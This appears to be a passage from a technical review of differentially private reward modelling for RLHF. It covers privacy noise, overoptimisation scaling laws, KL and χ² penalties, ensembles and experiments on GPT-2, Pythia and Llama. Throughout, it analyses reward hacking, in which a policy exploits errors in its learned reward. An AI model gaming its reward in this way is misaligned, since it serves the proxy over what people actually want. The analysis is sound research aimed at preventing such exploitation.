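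Rating several answers per prompt also helps. When Wen and colleagues used five answers instead of two, the average within-prompt correlation predicted PPO results slightly better than accuracy on pairs did (0.69 against 0.64). For PPO, comparing the best answers with middling ones was most useful, probably because training moves the policy towards high-scoring answers.

The policy's answers change as it trains, so measuring the reward model's accuracy once at the start is not enough. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a small simulation in which a reward model ranked the initial policy's answers accurately but became much less accurate as the policy changed. The true reward rose at first, then fell.

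Reward variance is also useful to measure, mainly because a very low value suggests that training will be slow. If the prompts are public, measuring it is post-processing and causes no further privacy loss. Accuracy is harder to measure privately. If the held-out labels are also privatised with randomised response at ε = 1, a true accuracy of 75% appears as 62%, and 70% appears as 59%. Developers can correct for this, but they need more labels to tell two reward models apart.

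The scale of the rewards matters when there is a KL penalty. Wen and colleagues found that calibration error, the mismatch between the win rates a reward model predicts and the actual ones, barely correlated with PPO results (0.06). But their main PPO runs had no penalty, so rescaling all the rewards uniformly could not change the best policy. The table suggests that calibration could matter a great deal when there is a penalty, unless developers adjust η.

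Developers could also estimate, without new labels, how much of the variance is signal. They would split the comparisons into two halves, train a private reward model on each, and correlate the two models' scores within prompts. The models' random errors are independent, so only the signal should be correlated. In the example with noise of 0.25, the correlation would be about 0.44, which equals ρ². Each record is in only one half, so releasing both models weakens privacy no more than releasing one. However, each model is noisier than one trained on all the data, and the test would miss errors that both models share, such as shrinkage or clipping bias.

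## Does harder optimisation magnify the privacy noise?

Harder optimisation usually magnifies the privacy noise. Training a policy harder, or choosing the best of more answers, raises the learned reward, but part of the rise comes from the reward model's errors. If the errors on different answers are unrelated, harder optimisation may simply help less than it should. If the reward model consistently overrates some kind of answer, the true reward can eventually fall, which researchers call overoptimisation.

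### The curves measured in 2022

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first systematic measurements of overoptimisation in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements of every policy would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" reward and had it label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models on up to 90,000 of these pairs, optimised GPT-3 policies against the smaller models, and tracked both the smaller models' rewards and the gold reward.

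The learned reward kept rising, but the gold reward rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gold reward closely followed

- d(α − βd) for best-of-N, and
- d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

Here α mostly sets how fast the reward rises at first, and β how soon it starts to fall. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gold reward is α²/(4β). Doubling β halves both the distance the policy can move before the gold reward falls and the highest gold reward it can reach. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

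Larger reward models had a smaller β. More data also raised the gold reward and reduced overoptimisation, but these effects did not follow as simple a formula. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. A larger policy gained less from training, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence as a smaller policy's.

These experiments had no label noise, because the answer the gold model scored higher was always labelled as the better one. Their closest guide to the effect of privacy is therefore the effect of having less data. Under randomised response at ε = 1, 1,000 noisy labels are worth at most 214 noise-free ones, so the threshold of 2,000 comparisons would rise to at least 9,400.

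### What later studies add

Overoptimisation extends beyond the models of 2022. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the overoptimisation curve for reinforcement learning also fits methods such as DPO. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the same pattern in RLHF, DPO and methods that select among finished answers.

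Gao and colleagues had left open how much optimisation a given dataset can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose that the best possible gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that developers allow. Once K passes about log M, further optimisation gains nothing and risks overoptimisation.

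They tested how the peak gold reward depends on M, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model, reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. With noiseless labels, √log M explained 97–99% of the variation in the peak gold reward. They then drew the labels at random from the Bradley–Terry model, which changed 33.6% of them, and √log M still explained about 95%.

If randomised response acts like a smaller dataset, this formula implies that the noise does surprisingly little harm. At ε = 1, 300,000 noisy labels are equivalent to at most 64,000 true ones, which lowers √log M by 6%. At ε = 0.1, they are equivalent to about 750, which lowers it by 28%. The best K also falls, by 1.5 at ε = 1 and by 6 at ε = 0.1. For best-of-N, K is about log N − 1, so developers should reduce N in proportion to the effective number of labels.

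This estimate is probably optimistic because Bradley–Terry noise mostly changes the labels of nearly equal answers, while randomised response flips obvious choices as often as close ones. Aouad and colleagues also selected or reweighted sampled answers instead of training policies.

### Best of 16 with independent errors

Suppose the true rewards of a prompt's answers follow a standard Gaussian distribution, and the reward model adds an independent standard Gaussian error to each. Choosing the best of 16 answers by true reward gives an average true reward of 1.77. The noisy scores have a standard deviation of √2, so the highest of 16 averages 1.77 × 1.41 = 2.50. Reward and error have the same variance, so on average the chosen answer has a true reward of about 1.25 and a score that is 1.25 too high.

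| Answers drawn | True reward when choosing by true reward | True reward when choosing by noisy score |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.25 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.29 |

With this much noise, developers need about 100 answers to match what they would get from 16 with a perfect reward model, but more answers always help. Gao and colleagues derive the same result for Gaussian rewards with independent Gaussian errors. They point out that their own gold rewards fell, so their reward models must have had other kinds of error.

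### An error that the policy can follow

Privacy noise changes a reward model's weights, so its errors are related across answers rather than drawn separately for each one. If the noise gives a feature too much weight, a policy that learns to use that feature on one prompt will use it on others.

Such a tilt does not always make the true reward fall. In the earlier Gaussian example, the average true reward keeps rising with η unless the tilt is large enough to reverse the overall direction of training. The features in that example have no upper limit, so the policy never runs out of better answers, though it can with real ones.

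Suppose the reference policy gives an ordinary useless answer 69% of the time, a good answer 30% of the time, and a useless answer with a rare feature 1% of the time. The true rewards are 0, 1 and 0. Noise in the weight of the rare feature gives the third answer a score of 1.5, and the other two scores are correct. Best-of-N returns the good answer if the draws include it and do not include the rare one, which has probability

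0.99^N − 0.69^N.

This is 30% for one draw, 88% for 10, 37% for 100 and almost zero for 1,000.

Noise that lowered the rare answer's score would have done no harm. But hard optimisation favours whichever answer has the largest error, so the risk grows with the number of rare features. If the noise in each weight has a standard deviation of 1, a single rare feature has a 16% chance of outscoring the good answer. With ten such features, the chance that at least one does is 82%.

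Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove how error and optimisation combine in the worst case. Let e be the root-mean-square reward error on the reference policy's answers, and let C measure how well those answers cover a good comparison policy. For large enough N, best-of-N falls short of that policy by at most the order of

C/N + e√N,

leaving out logarithmic factors and the reward range. The first term shrinks as more draws make a good answer more likely. The second grows because more draws also find more overrated answers, and on some problems no analysis could remove it. At ε = 1, local privacy multiplies the random part of e by about 2.2, which raises the second term as much as drawing 4.7 times as many answers.

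### Can a few extreme errors defeat the KL penalty?

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the KL penalty can fail completely if the reward error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error above t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t. A policy can then reach any average learned reward while staying as close as desired to the reference policy.

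If the reward model's error exceeds t with probability 1/t², it exceeds a million in one in a trillion answers from the reference policy. A policy that gives such answers one time in 100,000 raises its average learned reward by at least 10, at a KL divergence of only about 0.00015. Its other answers barely change, so its true reward may be no better than the reference policy's. With standard Gaussian errors, raising the average error by 10 requires a KL divergence of at least 50.

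Kwa and colleagues also prove that weakening the KL penalty raises the true reward without limit if the true reward and the error are independent and both light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit.

Gaussian noise in the weights of a linear reward cannot produce a heavy-tailed error if the features are bounded. The error on an answer is z·φ, where z is the noise in the weights and φ is the answer's feature vector, so if φ has length at most L, no score can be wrong by more than L|z|. With 20 features, noise of 0.1 in each weight and L = 1, this limit is typically about 0.45. Over repeated draws of the noise, the error on any one answer is Gaussian with a standard deviation of at most 0.1.

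This rules out the catastrophic case but not ordinary overoptimisation. In the three-answer example, an error of only 1.5 was enough to reduce the true reward to almost zero. The positive result does not apply there because the true reward is bounded and the error depends on the kind of answer.

The argument also does not cover deep reward models. When DP-SGD adds noise to every layer, the noisy weights multiply one another, and the product of three or more independent Gaussian variables is heavy-tailed. This heavy tail describes the chance of drawing a bad network, not the spread of scores within one network, but it means that the noise level alone no longer gives a simple limit on how wrong a score can be. A linear head on a frozen language model avoids this problem if developers bound the features.

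Tests on ordinary reward models are fairly reassuring. Kwa and colleagues found roughly Gaussian scores when Starling 7B, an open reward model, scored 16,000 answers from a Llama model. They also searched for inputs with extreme scores. Producing the highest-scoring one 1% of the time would have required a KL divergence of 13 and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. They caution that real errors are probably not independent of the true reward. Developers can repeat these tests on a private reward model without further privacy loss if the prompts are public. Clipping the scores also rules out extreme rewards.

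### A stronger KL penalty

A smaller η keeps the policy away from some overrated answers, but also from good ones. Gao and colleagues found that the gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved, so the penalty helped no more than stopping training early. They warn that this finding may depend on their training settings.

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested the penalty with 25% of labels flipped, the share that randomised response flips at ε = 1.1. With a single reward model, they had to lower η to 5 to prevent overoptimisation under PPO, which substantially reduced the policy's final gold reward.

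Developers can periodically replace the reference policy with the current one. In theory, k such stages lead to the same policy as a single stage with η multiplied by k. However, *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that training with these resets gives a similar learned reward but a significantly higher true reward. The danger therefore depends on how training reaches a policy, as well as on the policy's distance from the original reference.

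Developers can also replace the reward model during training. If they fit each new one to comparisons from new people, the earlier participants' privacy guarantee does not change, and the same noise no longer skews the policy throughout training. However, if the total number of participants is fixed, each reward model has less data.

### Using the known noise level

Developers do not know which noise they drew, but they know its distribution. For a linear reward, they can use it to set the margin that a pessimistic method subtracts from each score. If Σ is the covariance of the errors in the weights, and v is the difference between an answer's features and the reference policy's average features, the standard deviation of the error in the answer's relative score is

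√(vᵀΣv).

In the three-answer example, suppose the rare feature's weight has a standard deviation of 1 and the data measures the other weights precisely. Subtracting two standard deviations lowers the rare answer's score from 1.5 to −0.5. Best-of-N then returns the good answer whenever the draws include it, which happens 97% of the time with 10 draws and nearly 100% of the time with 100. However, the same margin would also reject a rare answer that really was excellent.

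Calculating Σ may use up some of the privacy budget. The effect of noise on the weights depends on how well the comparisons cover each feature. Under label privacy, developers can compute this coverage without using any of the budget, because the prompts and answers are not protected. Under record privacy, they need a private estimate of it. The margin must also allow for ordinary sampling error. Deep reward models have no equally simple formula.

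### Ensembles

An ensemble combines the scores of several reward models. Coste and colleagues trained five on the same data with different random seeds and tried three ways of combining their scores: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement.

With 25% of labels flipped, all three rules improved the final best-of-N result by up to about 75% over the average single model. Averaging still led to overoptimisation, but the two cautious rules did not, even with 12,500 answers per prompt. Under PPO, the cautious rules prevented overoptimisation with a penalty of η = 100, a twentieth of what a single model needed, with no notable loss of performance.

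These gains may not carry over fully to private reward models. Under local privacy, training five models on the same noisy labels causes no further privacy loss, but all five learn from the same flipped labels. With a linear reward and an exact fit, they would be identical. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) found that some reward hacking remained even when ensemble members were pretrained separately, because they all made similar errors. Uncorrected label flips give the members a shared bias, and *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that as such an ensemble grows, its policy converges to the policy for the biased average reward.

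Central privacy allows each model to have its own noise, but the models must share either the data or the privacy budget. If developers split the records among five linear models, each has five times the privacy error of one model trained on everything. Averaging the models reduces this error by a factor of √5, so the ensemble has 2.2 times the privacy error of the single model. Giving every model all the records and a fifth of ε has the same result. Tighter accounting for Gaussian noise can at best remove this disadvantage, because five noisy copies of the same quantity contain no more information about it than their average does. The cautious rules could still help by marking down answers on which the noisy models disagree.

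### A penalty that grows faster than KL

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) argues that the KL penalty is too weak to prevent overoptimisation, and adds a penalty based on the χ² divergence. This divergence is half the average of (π(a|x)/π₀(a|x) − 1)² over the reference policy's answers. If a policy gives an answer 10% of the time and the reference policy gives it once in a million times, the KL divergence is about 1.1, but the χ² divergence is about 5,000.

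The χ² divergence also limits how much reward error a policy can encounter. Let C(π) be the average of π(a|x)/π₀(a|x) over the policy's own answers, which equals one plus twice the χ² divergence. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

average |Δ| on the policy's answers ≤ √C(π) × e,

where Δ is the reward error and e is again its root-mean-square value on the reference policy's answers. A χ² penalty therefore acts as a form of pessimism, without a separate uncertainty estimate for each answer. In the three-answer example, e is 0.15. A policy that always gives the rare answer has C(π) = 100, so the bound is 1.5, exactly the error in that answer's score.

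The χ² penalty also changes how the best policy's probabilities depend on reward. Under a KL penalty, the probability of an answer can grow exponentially with η times its reward, but under a χ² penalty it grows at most roughly linearly. The next table shows the three-answer example under each penalty, with weight 1/η.

| η | Good answer with a KL penalty | Good answer with a χ² penalty |
|---|---|---|
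| 1 | 53% | 51% |
| 3 | 79% | 92% |
| 10 | 17% | 92% |
| 30 | 0% | 82% |

The χ² penalty leaves developers a much wider range of safe settings, but a large enough η still leads to the overrated answer.

Neither penalty works everywhere. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) tested penalties based on KL and on the square root of χ² in four gridworlds, small simulated environments in which the observed reward differs from the true one. A useful penalty had to rank a policy trained on the true reward above both the safe starting policy and a policy that exploited the observed reward. In nine of 16 combinations of environment, penalty and type of policy, no penalty weight produced this ranking in any of ten runs. However, the errors in the observed reward were built into the environments, so random privacy noise may be easier to control.

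Huang, Block and colleagues apply the χ² penalty when selecting answers, without training a policy. Their method draws N answers and uses their scores to estimate a threshold. It then draws a second set and accepts an answer with probability proportional to how far its score exceeds the threshold. The parameter η sets how cautious the method is, so N affects only the amount of computation. With a suitable η, the shortfall is at most of the order of e√(C(π)), where π is the comparison policy, and no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor in the worst case. On a set of school mathematics problems, best-of-N became less accurate as N grew large, but the χ² method did not.

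This guarantee doesn't depend on what causes the reward error, so it also applies to private reward models. The selection is post-processing, so it adds no privacy loss. The best η is proportional to √C/e, so if the error is 2.2 times as large, the best η is 2.2 times smaller. But developers know neither C nor e exactly, so they still have to tune η.

### SquareχPO

*Square χPO* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) adds privacy to the χ² approach. Its method, SquareχPO, fits the policy directly to the comparisons, as DPO does. For each comparison, it computes the policy's implied preference on a scale from −1 to 1. It then minimises the squared difference between this number and the reported label multiplied by 1/s, which corrects for the flips.

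Under local label privacy and with a suitable penalty weight, the policy's average reward falls short of any chosen comparison policy's by at most the order of

κ × (1/s) × √(log|Π|/n).

|Π| is the number of candidate policies, and κ is now √C times factors that depend on the reward range, including e^(2R) for rewards between 0 and R. The data has to cover only the comparison policy, and the rewards need not be linear. The bound does assume that the candidates include the best policy under the combined χ² and KL penalty.

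Weng and colleagues later reached the same rate for a χ² method that uses maximum likelihood. They also proved that if an adversary corrupts a share α of the labels, the extra loss for SquareχPO is proportional to α, or to α/s when the corruption comes after randomised response. The earlier bounds were proportional to the square roots of these quantities, which are larger when α is small.

For central privacy, SquareχPO protects the whole record with δ = 0. It picks a policy at random, with probability proportional to exp(−ε × loss/8). This choice is private because changing one record changes the loss by at most 4. The bound is the same as before, except that 1 + 1/√ε replaces 1/s. At ε = 0.1, this factor is 4.2 under central privacy and 20 under local privacy, but at ε = 1 the two are nearly equal, at 2 under central privacy and 2.2 under local.

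The central version is not yet practical, because sampling from all possible policies in this way is infeasible for a language model. Zhou, Wu and colleagues present it as a benchmark for future algorithms. For now, developers who want central privacy and a χ² penalty can train a private reward model and then apply the penalty.

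## What happens when language models are trained on private rewards?

Four research groups have trained language models on private rewards. With a moderate privacy budget, preference training usually improves the policy, but by less than it would without privacy. With a strict budget, it sometimes makes the policy worse. Most of the experiments also changed something besides the noise in the reward model, so it is hard to tell how much of the effect comes from that noise. Cho and Sun also worked with a language model, but they used best-of-N instead of training a policy.

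### Noise at every stage

Wu, Inan and colleagues ran the first of these experiments on three sizes of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. In their slides for the 2024 ICLR conference, they give the example of an app that creates designs from users' prompts and learns from their feedback, although its developers are not allowed to look at either.

Their test task was to summarise Reddit posts in the way people prefer. They used 100,000 posts with summaries for supervised fine-tuning, 179,000 human comparisons for the reward model and 200,000 posts for PPO. They ran all three stages with DP-SGD. They assumed that nobody contributes to more than one of these datasets, so each stage could use the full ε.

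A reward model trained without privacy scored all the policies, since a private one would be less accurate. The table gives the average score of the supervised fine-tuned model at each ε, followed by the average score after the preference stage at the same ε.

| Policy | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | No privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.44 → 0.22 | 0.48 → 0.53 | 0.50 → 0.68 | 0.49 → 0.69 | 0.63 → 1.53 |
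| GPT-2 Medium | 0.68 → 0.59 | 0.66 → 0.92 | 0.65 → 0.92 | 0.65 → 0.86 | 0.70 → 1.76 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.51 → 0.40 | 0.51 → 1.14 | 0.52 → 1.06 | 0.51 → 0.93 | 0.54 → 1.49 |

Noise did little harm to supervised fine-tuning but a lot to preference training. At ε = 1, preference training lowered the score for all three model sizes. At ε = 4, it raised the scores by 0.18, 0.27 and 0.54, which are 20%, 25% and 57% of the gains without privacy.

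A larger ε did not always help. The best private policy was GPT-2 Large at ε = 2, and its score fell as ε rose to 4 and then 8. Wu, Inan and colleagues think more tuning of the training settings is needed to understand this. Chance could also explain the drop, because they report no repeat runs for this task. In a simpler task with three runs per setting, the 95% confidence interval for the smallest model at ε = 1 was ±0.81.

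The comparison with the non-private policies probably overstates how much privacy lowers scores. Only the non-private policies were trained against the reward model used for scoring, so their scores include any gains from learning to exploit its errors. This bias cannot explain the drop at ε = 1, however, because neither score in that comparison comes from a policy trained against that model.

### Was the reward model to blame?

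The reward model needs to be private even though PPO already adds noise in this design, because that noise protects only the prompts. Changing one preference record could alter the reward model and therefore the score of every answer in the batch. DP-SGD's cap on each prompt's gradient does not limit that influence.

DP-SGD also needs less noise because each update uses a random sample of the data, which usually leaves out any given record. The preference records do not get this benefit, because every score in every batch depends on all of them. Wu, Inan and colleagues give this as their reason for making the reward model private. They leave open whether another scheme could protect the final policy without a private reward model.

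As a result, the preference stage has two sources of noise, and we cannot tell from the scores how much harm each one did. The paper's other task allows a partial comparison because its reward had no privacy noise. In that task, the same three models learned to complete film reviews in a positive tone, and a public sentiment classifier supplied the reward. Supervised fine-tuning and PPO still used DP-SGD.

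On the film reviews at ε = 4, the private policies kept 86–97% of the improvement that non-private training made over the original GPT-2 models, but on the Reddit summaries they kept only 43–72%. The private policies also trained for much less time on Reddit, so the private reward model may not be the only cause of the difference. Wu, Inan and colleagues say they had to shorten training because of limited computing power, and that this hurt the private runs. Private PPO went through the Reddit posts once and the film reviews 100 times. If the other settings carried over from the film reviews, as the paper's appendix implies, the private policies made about 780 updates on Reddit and the non-private ones about 50,000.

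At ε = 4, the largest policy kept 57% of the gain from preference training and the smallest kept only 20%, even though all the policies used the smallest GPT-2 as their reward model. Reward error would explain this difference only if it harmed small policies more than large ones. Gao, Schulman and Hilton's experiments give little reason to expect that, since their larger and smaller policies began to overoptimise at about the same divergence. Noise and short training in PPO therefore probably account for much of the loss.

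A strict privacy budget can remove much of the improvement from training, even with a perfect reward. At ε = 1, GPT-2 Large kept only 27% of its improvement on the film reviews, although its training settings had been tuned for ε = 4.

Two more runs at each ε would show how much of the performance loss comes from the reward model. One would train a policy with ordinary PPO on the private reward model, and the other would use private PPO on the ordinary reward model. Neither policy would have the full privacy guarantee.

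### Private rewards that choose the training data

In *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment*, Gao and Yang add no noise to the policy's training. Their method, DPPrefSyn, uses private reward models to create a synthetic preference dataset, on which developers can then train any policy. It has five steps:

1. A public embedding model converts each answer, together with its prompt, into a list of about a thousand numbers. The method subtracts the rejected answer's list from the preferred answer's.
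2. A private form of principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, reduces each difference to 20 numbers.
3. A private clustering algorithm sorts the records into five groups, which should correspond roughly to different tastes.
4. DP-SGD fits a linear reward model to each group.
5. A language model, the generator, writes five answers to each of many public prompts. For each prompt, the method picks one group's reward model at random, with larger groups more likely. It labels the top-scoring answer as preferred and the lowest-scoring one as rejected, and drops the pair if their scores differ by less than 0.5.

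The reward models receive three quarters of the privacy budget, and the analysis and clustering share the rest. Step 5 is meant to be post-processing, but the published algorithm counts the group sizes without adding noise, and the privacy proof does not account for these counts. Adding noise to them would fix this with little effect on the results, because the method keeps only groups with more than a thousand records.

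Gao and Yang trained Pythia-2.8B on the synthetic pairs, first to imitate the preferred answers and then with DPO, using η = 10. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to judge how often the policy's answers beat the preferred answers in a test set. The private data came from Anthropic-HH (160,800 comparisons of answers for helpfulness and harmlessness), TL;DR (92,858 comparisons of summaries), and OpenAssistant (14,167 comparisons of answers from an assistant).

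The next table gives the final win rates in per cent, averaged over five random seeds. The figures in brackets are the percentage points DPO added after supervised training.

| Dataset | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | No privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-HH | 55.08 (0.18) | 55.96 (0.77) | 56.48 (1.27) | 56.51 (1.56) | 56.86 (1.23) | 57.53 (1.58) |
| TL;DR | 67.50 (5.58) | 68.07 (5.93) | 68.54 (6.05) | 68.56 (5.84) | 71.01 (8.72) | 72.20 (9.65) |
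| OpenAssistant | 9.86 (0.90) | 10.31 (1.24) | 11.04 (1.94) | 11.85 (2.52) | 12.05 (2.42) | 12.36 (2.56) |

Even at ε = 0.5, the strictest privacy setting, the policies' final win rates were only 2.5 to 4.7 percentage points lower than without noise. Before any training, Pythia won 12.14% of comparisons on Anthropic-HH, 11.64% on TL;DR and 2.11% on OpenAssistant. The policies trained at ε = 0.5 kept 95%, 92% and 76%, respectively, of the improvement achieved without noise.

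But most of this improvement came from supervised training. At ε = 0.5, the gain from DPO was only 11% of the non-private gain on Anthropic-HH, 58% on TL;DR and 35% on OpenAssistant. At ε = 4, it was almost as large as the non-private gain on Anthropic-HH and OpenAssistant, but not on TL;DR.

Some of these differences could be chance. The win rates at ε = 0.5 and without privacy had standard deviations of about 0.4 to 1.2 points across seeds. If we treat all the runs as independent, the drop in DPO's gain at ε = 0.5 is about 4 times its standard error on TL;DR and 3.5 times on OpenAssistant, but less than twice on Anthropic-HH.

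The gain from DPO also reflects only part of the noise's effect, because the private reward models had already chosen the answers for supervised training. In the earlier Gaussian model with independent errors, the top-scoring of five answers has a true reward 1.16ρ standard deviations above average, where ρ is the correlation between learned and true rewards. The gap in true reward between the top-scoring and lowest-scoring answers averages 2.33ρ standard deviations. A noisier reward model therefore selects worse answers for supervised training and less informative pairs for DPO. In the experiment, scores after supervised training alone were 0.6 to 1.1 points lower at ε = 0.5 than without privacy.

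The drop in the final win rate is therefore the better measure of how much the noise harmed the policy, and it includes the effect of noise from the clustering and the principal component analysis. To measure how much the rewards contributed in the first place, Gao and Yang would need a control that picks answers at random from the same generator.

### What the generator contributes

The main experiments used LLaMA-7B-chat, which was already tuned to follow instructions, as the generator. On TL;DR, supervised training on its summaries gave a win rate of 62.55% without privacy, compared with 23.82% for training on the original dataset. Training on the generator's answers also explains how a private policy can beat a non-private one. On Anthropic-HH, training on the synthetic data at ε = 0.5 gave a win rate of 55.08%, compared with 38.72% for training on the original data without privacy. The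 two policies learned from different answers, so the comparison does not show that the noise was harmless.

For some policies, the choice of generator (the model that supplied the answers) mattered far more than the noise. Gao and Yang trained Qwen-3-4B on OpenAssistant preferences at ε = 4. The policy reached 51.69% with answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 86.52% with answers from Qwen-3-4B-Instruct. Removing the noise added only 0.4 points in the first case and 0.6 in the second. Changing the generator made almost no difference to another policy, Gemma-2-2B.

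More public prompts also helped. On OpenAssistant at ε = 4, increasing the number of prompts from 5,000 to 52,000 raised Pythia's final win rate from 9.44% to 11.85%. The whole difference came from supervised training, since the preference step, DPO, added about 2.6 points with the smaller set and 2.5 with the larger one.

Gao and Yang also varied the number of answers per prompt, which determines how strongly the method selects on the private rewards. The final win rate rose from 10.93% with three answers to 11.85% with five, then fell to 11.29% with eight. The drop could be mild overoptimisation, but it is close to its standard error.

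They tried PPO only on OpenAssistant, training one reward model per group and averaging the models' scores to get the reward. At ε = 4, PPO raised the win rate from 9.33% after supervised training to 10.11%, below DPO's 11.85%. The comparison without privacy reached 7.08%, but it used the original data instead of synthetic data, so noise is not the only difference between the two. The result shows that PPO can improve a policy with rewards derived from private reward models, but it doesn't show how much more the policy would have gained without the noise.

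### PPO on flipped labels

Wu, Thareja and colleagues tested the offline method from their theory, which uses randomised response. They used 38,821 comparisons from the Anthropic data to train a reward model based on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, and then trained a policy of the same size with PPO. They added privacy noise only to the labels.

The policy's win rate was 53.0% at ε = 0.1, 55.4% at ε = 0.5 and 60.7% at ε = 2. The model before preference training scored 53.8%. Wu, Thareja and colleagues do not say who judged the policies' answers or what they were compared with. If each win rate comes from one judgement for each of the 2,313 test examples, differences of one or two points could easily be chance, but the rise to 60.7% is unlikely to be.

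These results fit the earlier estimates of how much information flipped labels contain. The 38,821 noisy labels contain at most as much information as about 100 true labels at ε = 0.1, 2,300 at ε = 0.5 and 22,500 at ε = 2. Although Gao, Schulman and Hilton used different models and data, their threshold of about 2,000 comparisons for a useful reward model would explain why the policy clearly improved only at ε = 2.

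The experiment does not show how much the privacy noise hurt the policy, because it did not test the same method without noise. The non-private comparison policy was trained with DPO and reached 70.4%. Wu, Thareja and colleagues suggest that the flipped labels and their pessimistic correction both limited their policy's performance. PPO training was also short, with 500 rounds of 16 answers each and at most 64 tokens per answer.

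The strength of the KL penalty is also unclear. The paper gives the penalty's parameter as 0.1. By the definition in the paper's theory, this means η = 0.1, which would keep the policy very close to the reference. In most PPO software, 0.1 would be the weight of the penalty, so η would be 10.

They also report that the training losses fell further at larger ε, and treat this as a sign of more effective learning. The value loss, for example, was 0.072 at ε = 0.1 and 0.062 at ε = 2. But this loss measures how well the algorithm predicts the learned reward, so it is only weak evidence of whether people would like the answers.

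### Protecting all of a person's labels

Zhang and colleagues come closest to isolating the effect of reward noise in their tests of AUP-RLHF, their user-level method. The prompts and answers are public in their setting, so supervised fine-tuning and PPO need no noise. To build the reward models, they retrained only the last layer of public text models on the private labels. They then used these reward models to train Gemma-2-2B and Llama-2-7B with PPO.

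In a test on Reddit summaries with 1,800 users and 50 labels from each, GPT-4 compared the policy's summaries with those of the model before preference training. A win rate of 50% would mean no change. With Gemma-2-2B, the policy won 39% of comparisons at ε = 3 and 63% at ε = 8. The noise level in reward training was 0.461 at ε = 3 and 0.189 at ε = 8. The three other user-level methods tested also stayed below 50% at ε = 3.

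This is the clearest evidence so far that reward noise alone can make a policy worse than the model it started from. PPO itself added no privacy noise, and the same procedure worked at ε = 8, where the reward model was less noisy. However, Zhang and colleagues do not report how much the win rates vary between runs.

The harm is also greater than the earlier Gaussian example predicts. In that example, the policy's average true reward still rose under heavy noise, and the policy was worse than the reference only once the KL penalty was subtracted. GPT-4 judged the summaries without any penalty and still preferred the original model's. This is probably because a language model's writing deteriorates when training pushes it far in an arbitrary direction, an effect the Gaussian example doesn't include.

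By contrast, Wu, Thareja and colleagues' policy barely changed at ε = 0.1, even though its reward model had almost no useful information. The policy may not have moved far enough for a bad reward to make it much worse. Their learning rate was 0.000001, a tenth of Zhang and colleagues', though the two groups also trained their policies in different ways.

In their other task, Zhang and colleagues trained policies to write positive film reviews, using 10 labels from each of 2,500 users. They used a separate sentiment model's scores in place of the true reward and plotted them against the policy's KL divergence from the starting model. At the same divergence, policies scored higher at ε = 8 than at ε = 3.

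The reward model for film reviews started from a network that had already learned to recognise sentiment in tweets, so it had less to learn from the private labels. The one for summaries started from a network trained to detect whether one sentence follows from another. This may partly explain why summaries needed a larger ε.

### The experiments side by side

The size of the reward model may explain some of the differences between the experiments' results. Gao and Yang's reward models have only 20 weights each, and their policies improved even at ε = 0.5. Wu, Inan and colleagues adjusted on the order of 100,000 weights in theirs, and their policies got worse at ε = 1. In the theory for linear rewards, privacy error also grows with the number of weights. But Wu, Inan and colleagues added noise to PPO as well, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reward model size. None of the policies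 in these experiments had more than 8 billion parameters.

The ε values in the table below describe different privacy guarantees. Label privacy at ε = 2 leaves the prompt unprotected, while Zhang and colleagues' ε = 3 covers up to 50 labels from one person. Gao and Yang set δ to one over the number of records, as do Wu, Inan and colleagues. This is too large for a strong guarantee, though Wu, Inan and colleagues note that a smaller δ would raise ε only slightly.

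| Experiment | Design | Privacy | ε | Judge | Loss against the non-private version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu, Inan and colleagues, Reddit summaries | Noise in supervised training, reward model and PPO | Central, records | 4 | Non-private reward model | 0.43 to 0.85 points of reward |
| Gao and Yang | Private rewards choose the data for supervised training and DPO | Central, records | 0.5 | GPT-4o | 2.5 to 4.7 percentage points |
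| Gao and Yang | The same | Central, records | 4 | GPT-4o | 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points |
| Wu, Thareja and colleagues | Flipped labels for the reward model, then PPO | Local, labels | 0.1 to 2 | Not named | Unknown; 9.7 percentage points below non-private DPO at ε = 2 |
| Zhang and colleagues, Reddit summaries | Noise in the reward model's last layer, then PPO | Central, all of a user's labels | 3 and 8 | GPT-4 | Shown only in graphs; win rates of 39% and 63% against the starting model |
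| Zhang and colleagues, film reviews | The same | Central, all of a user's labels | 3 and 8 | Separate sentiment model | Shown only in graphs |

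## Is it better to add the noise to the reward model or to the policy?

If the whole record needs protection, it is usually better to add the noise to the reward model, mainly because developers can keep the part they train very small. If only the label needs protection, developers can add the noise to the label itself and then train either a reward model or the policy. The evidence for both conclusions is incomplete, because researchers don't seem to have compared the two routes by grading the answers they produce.

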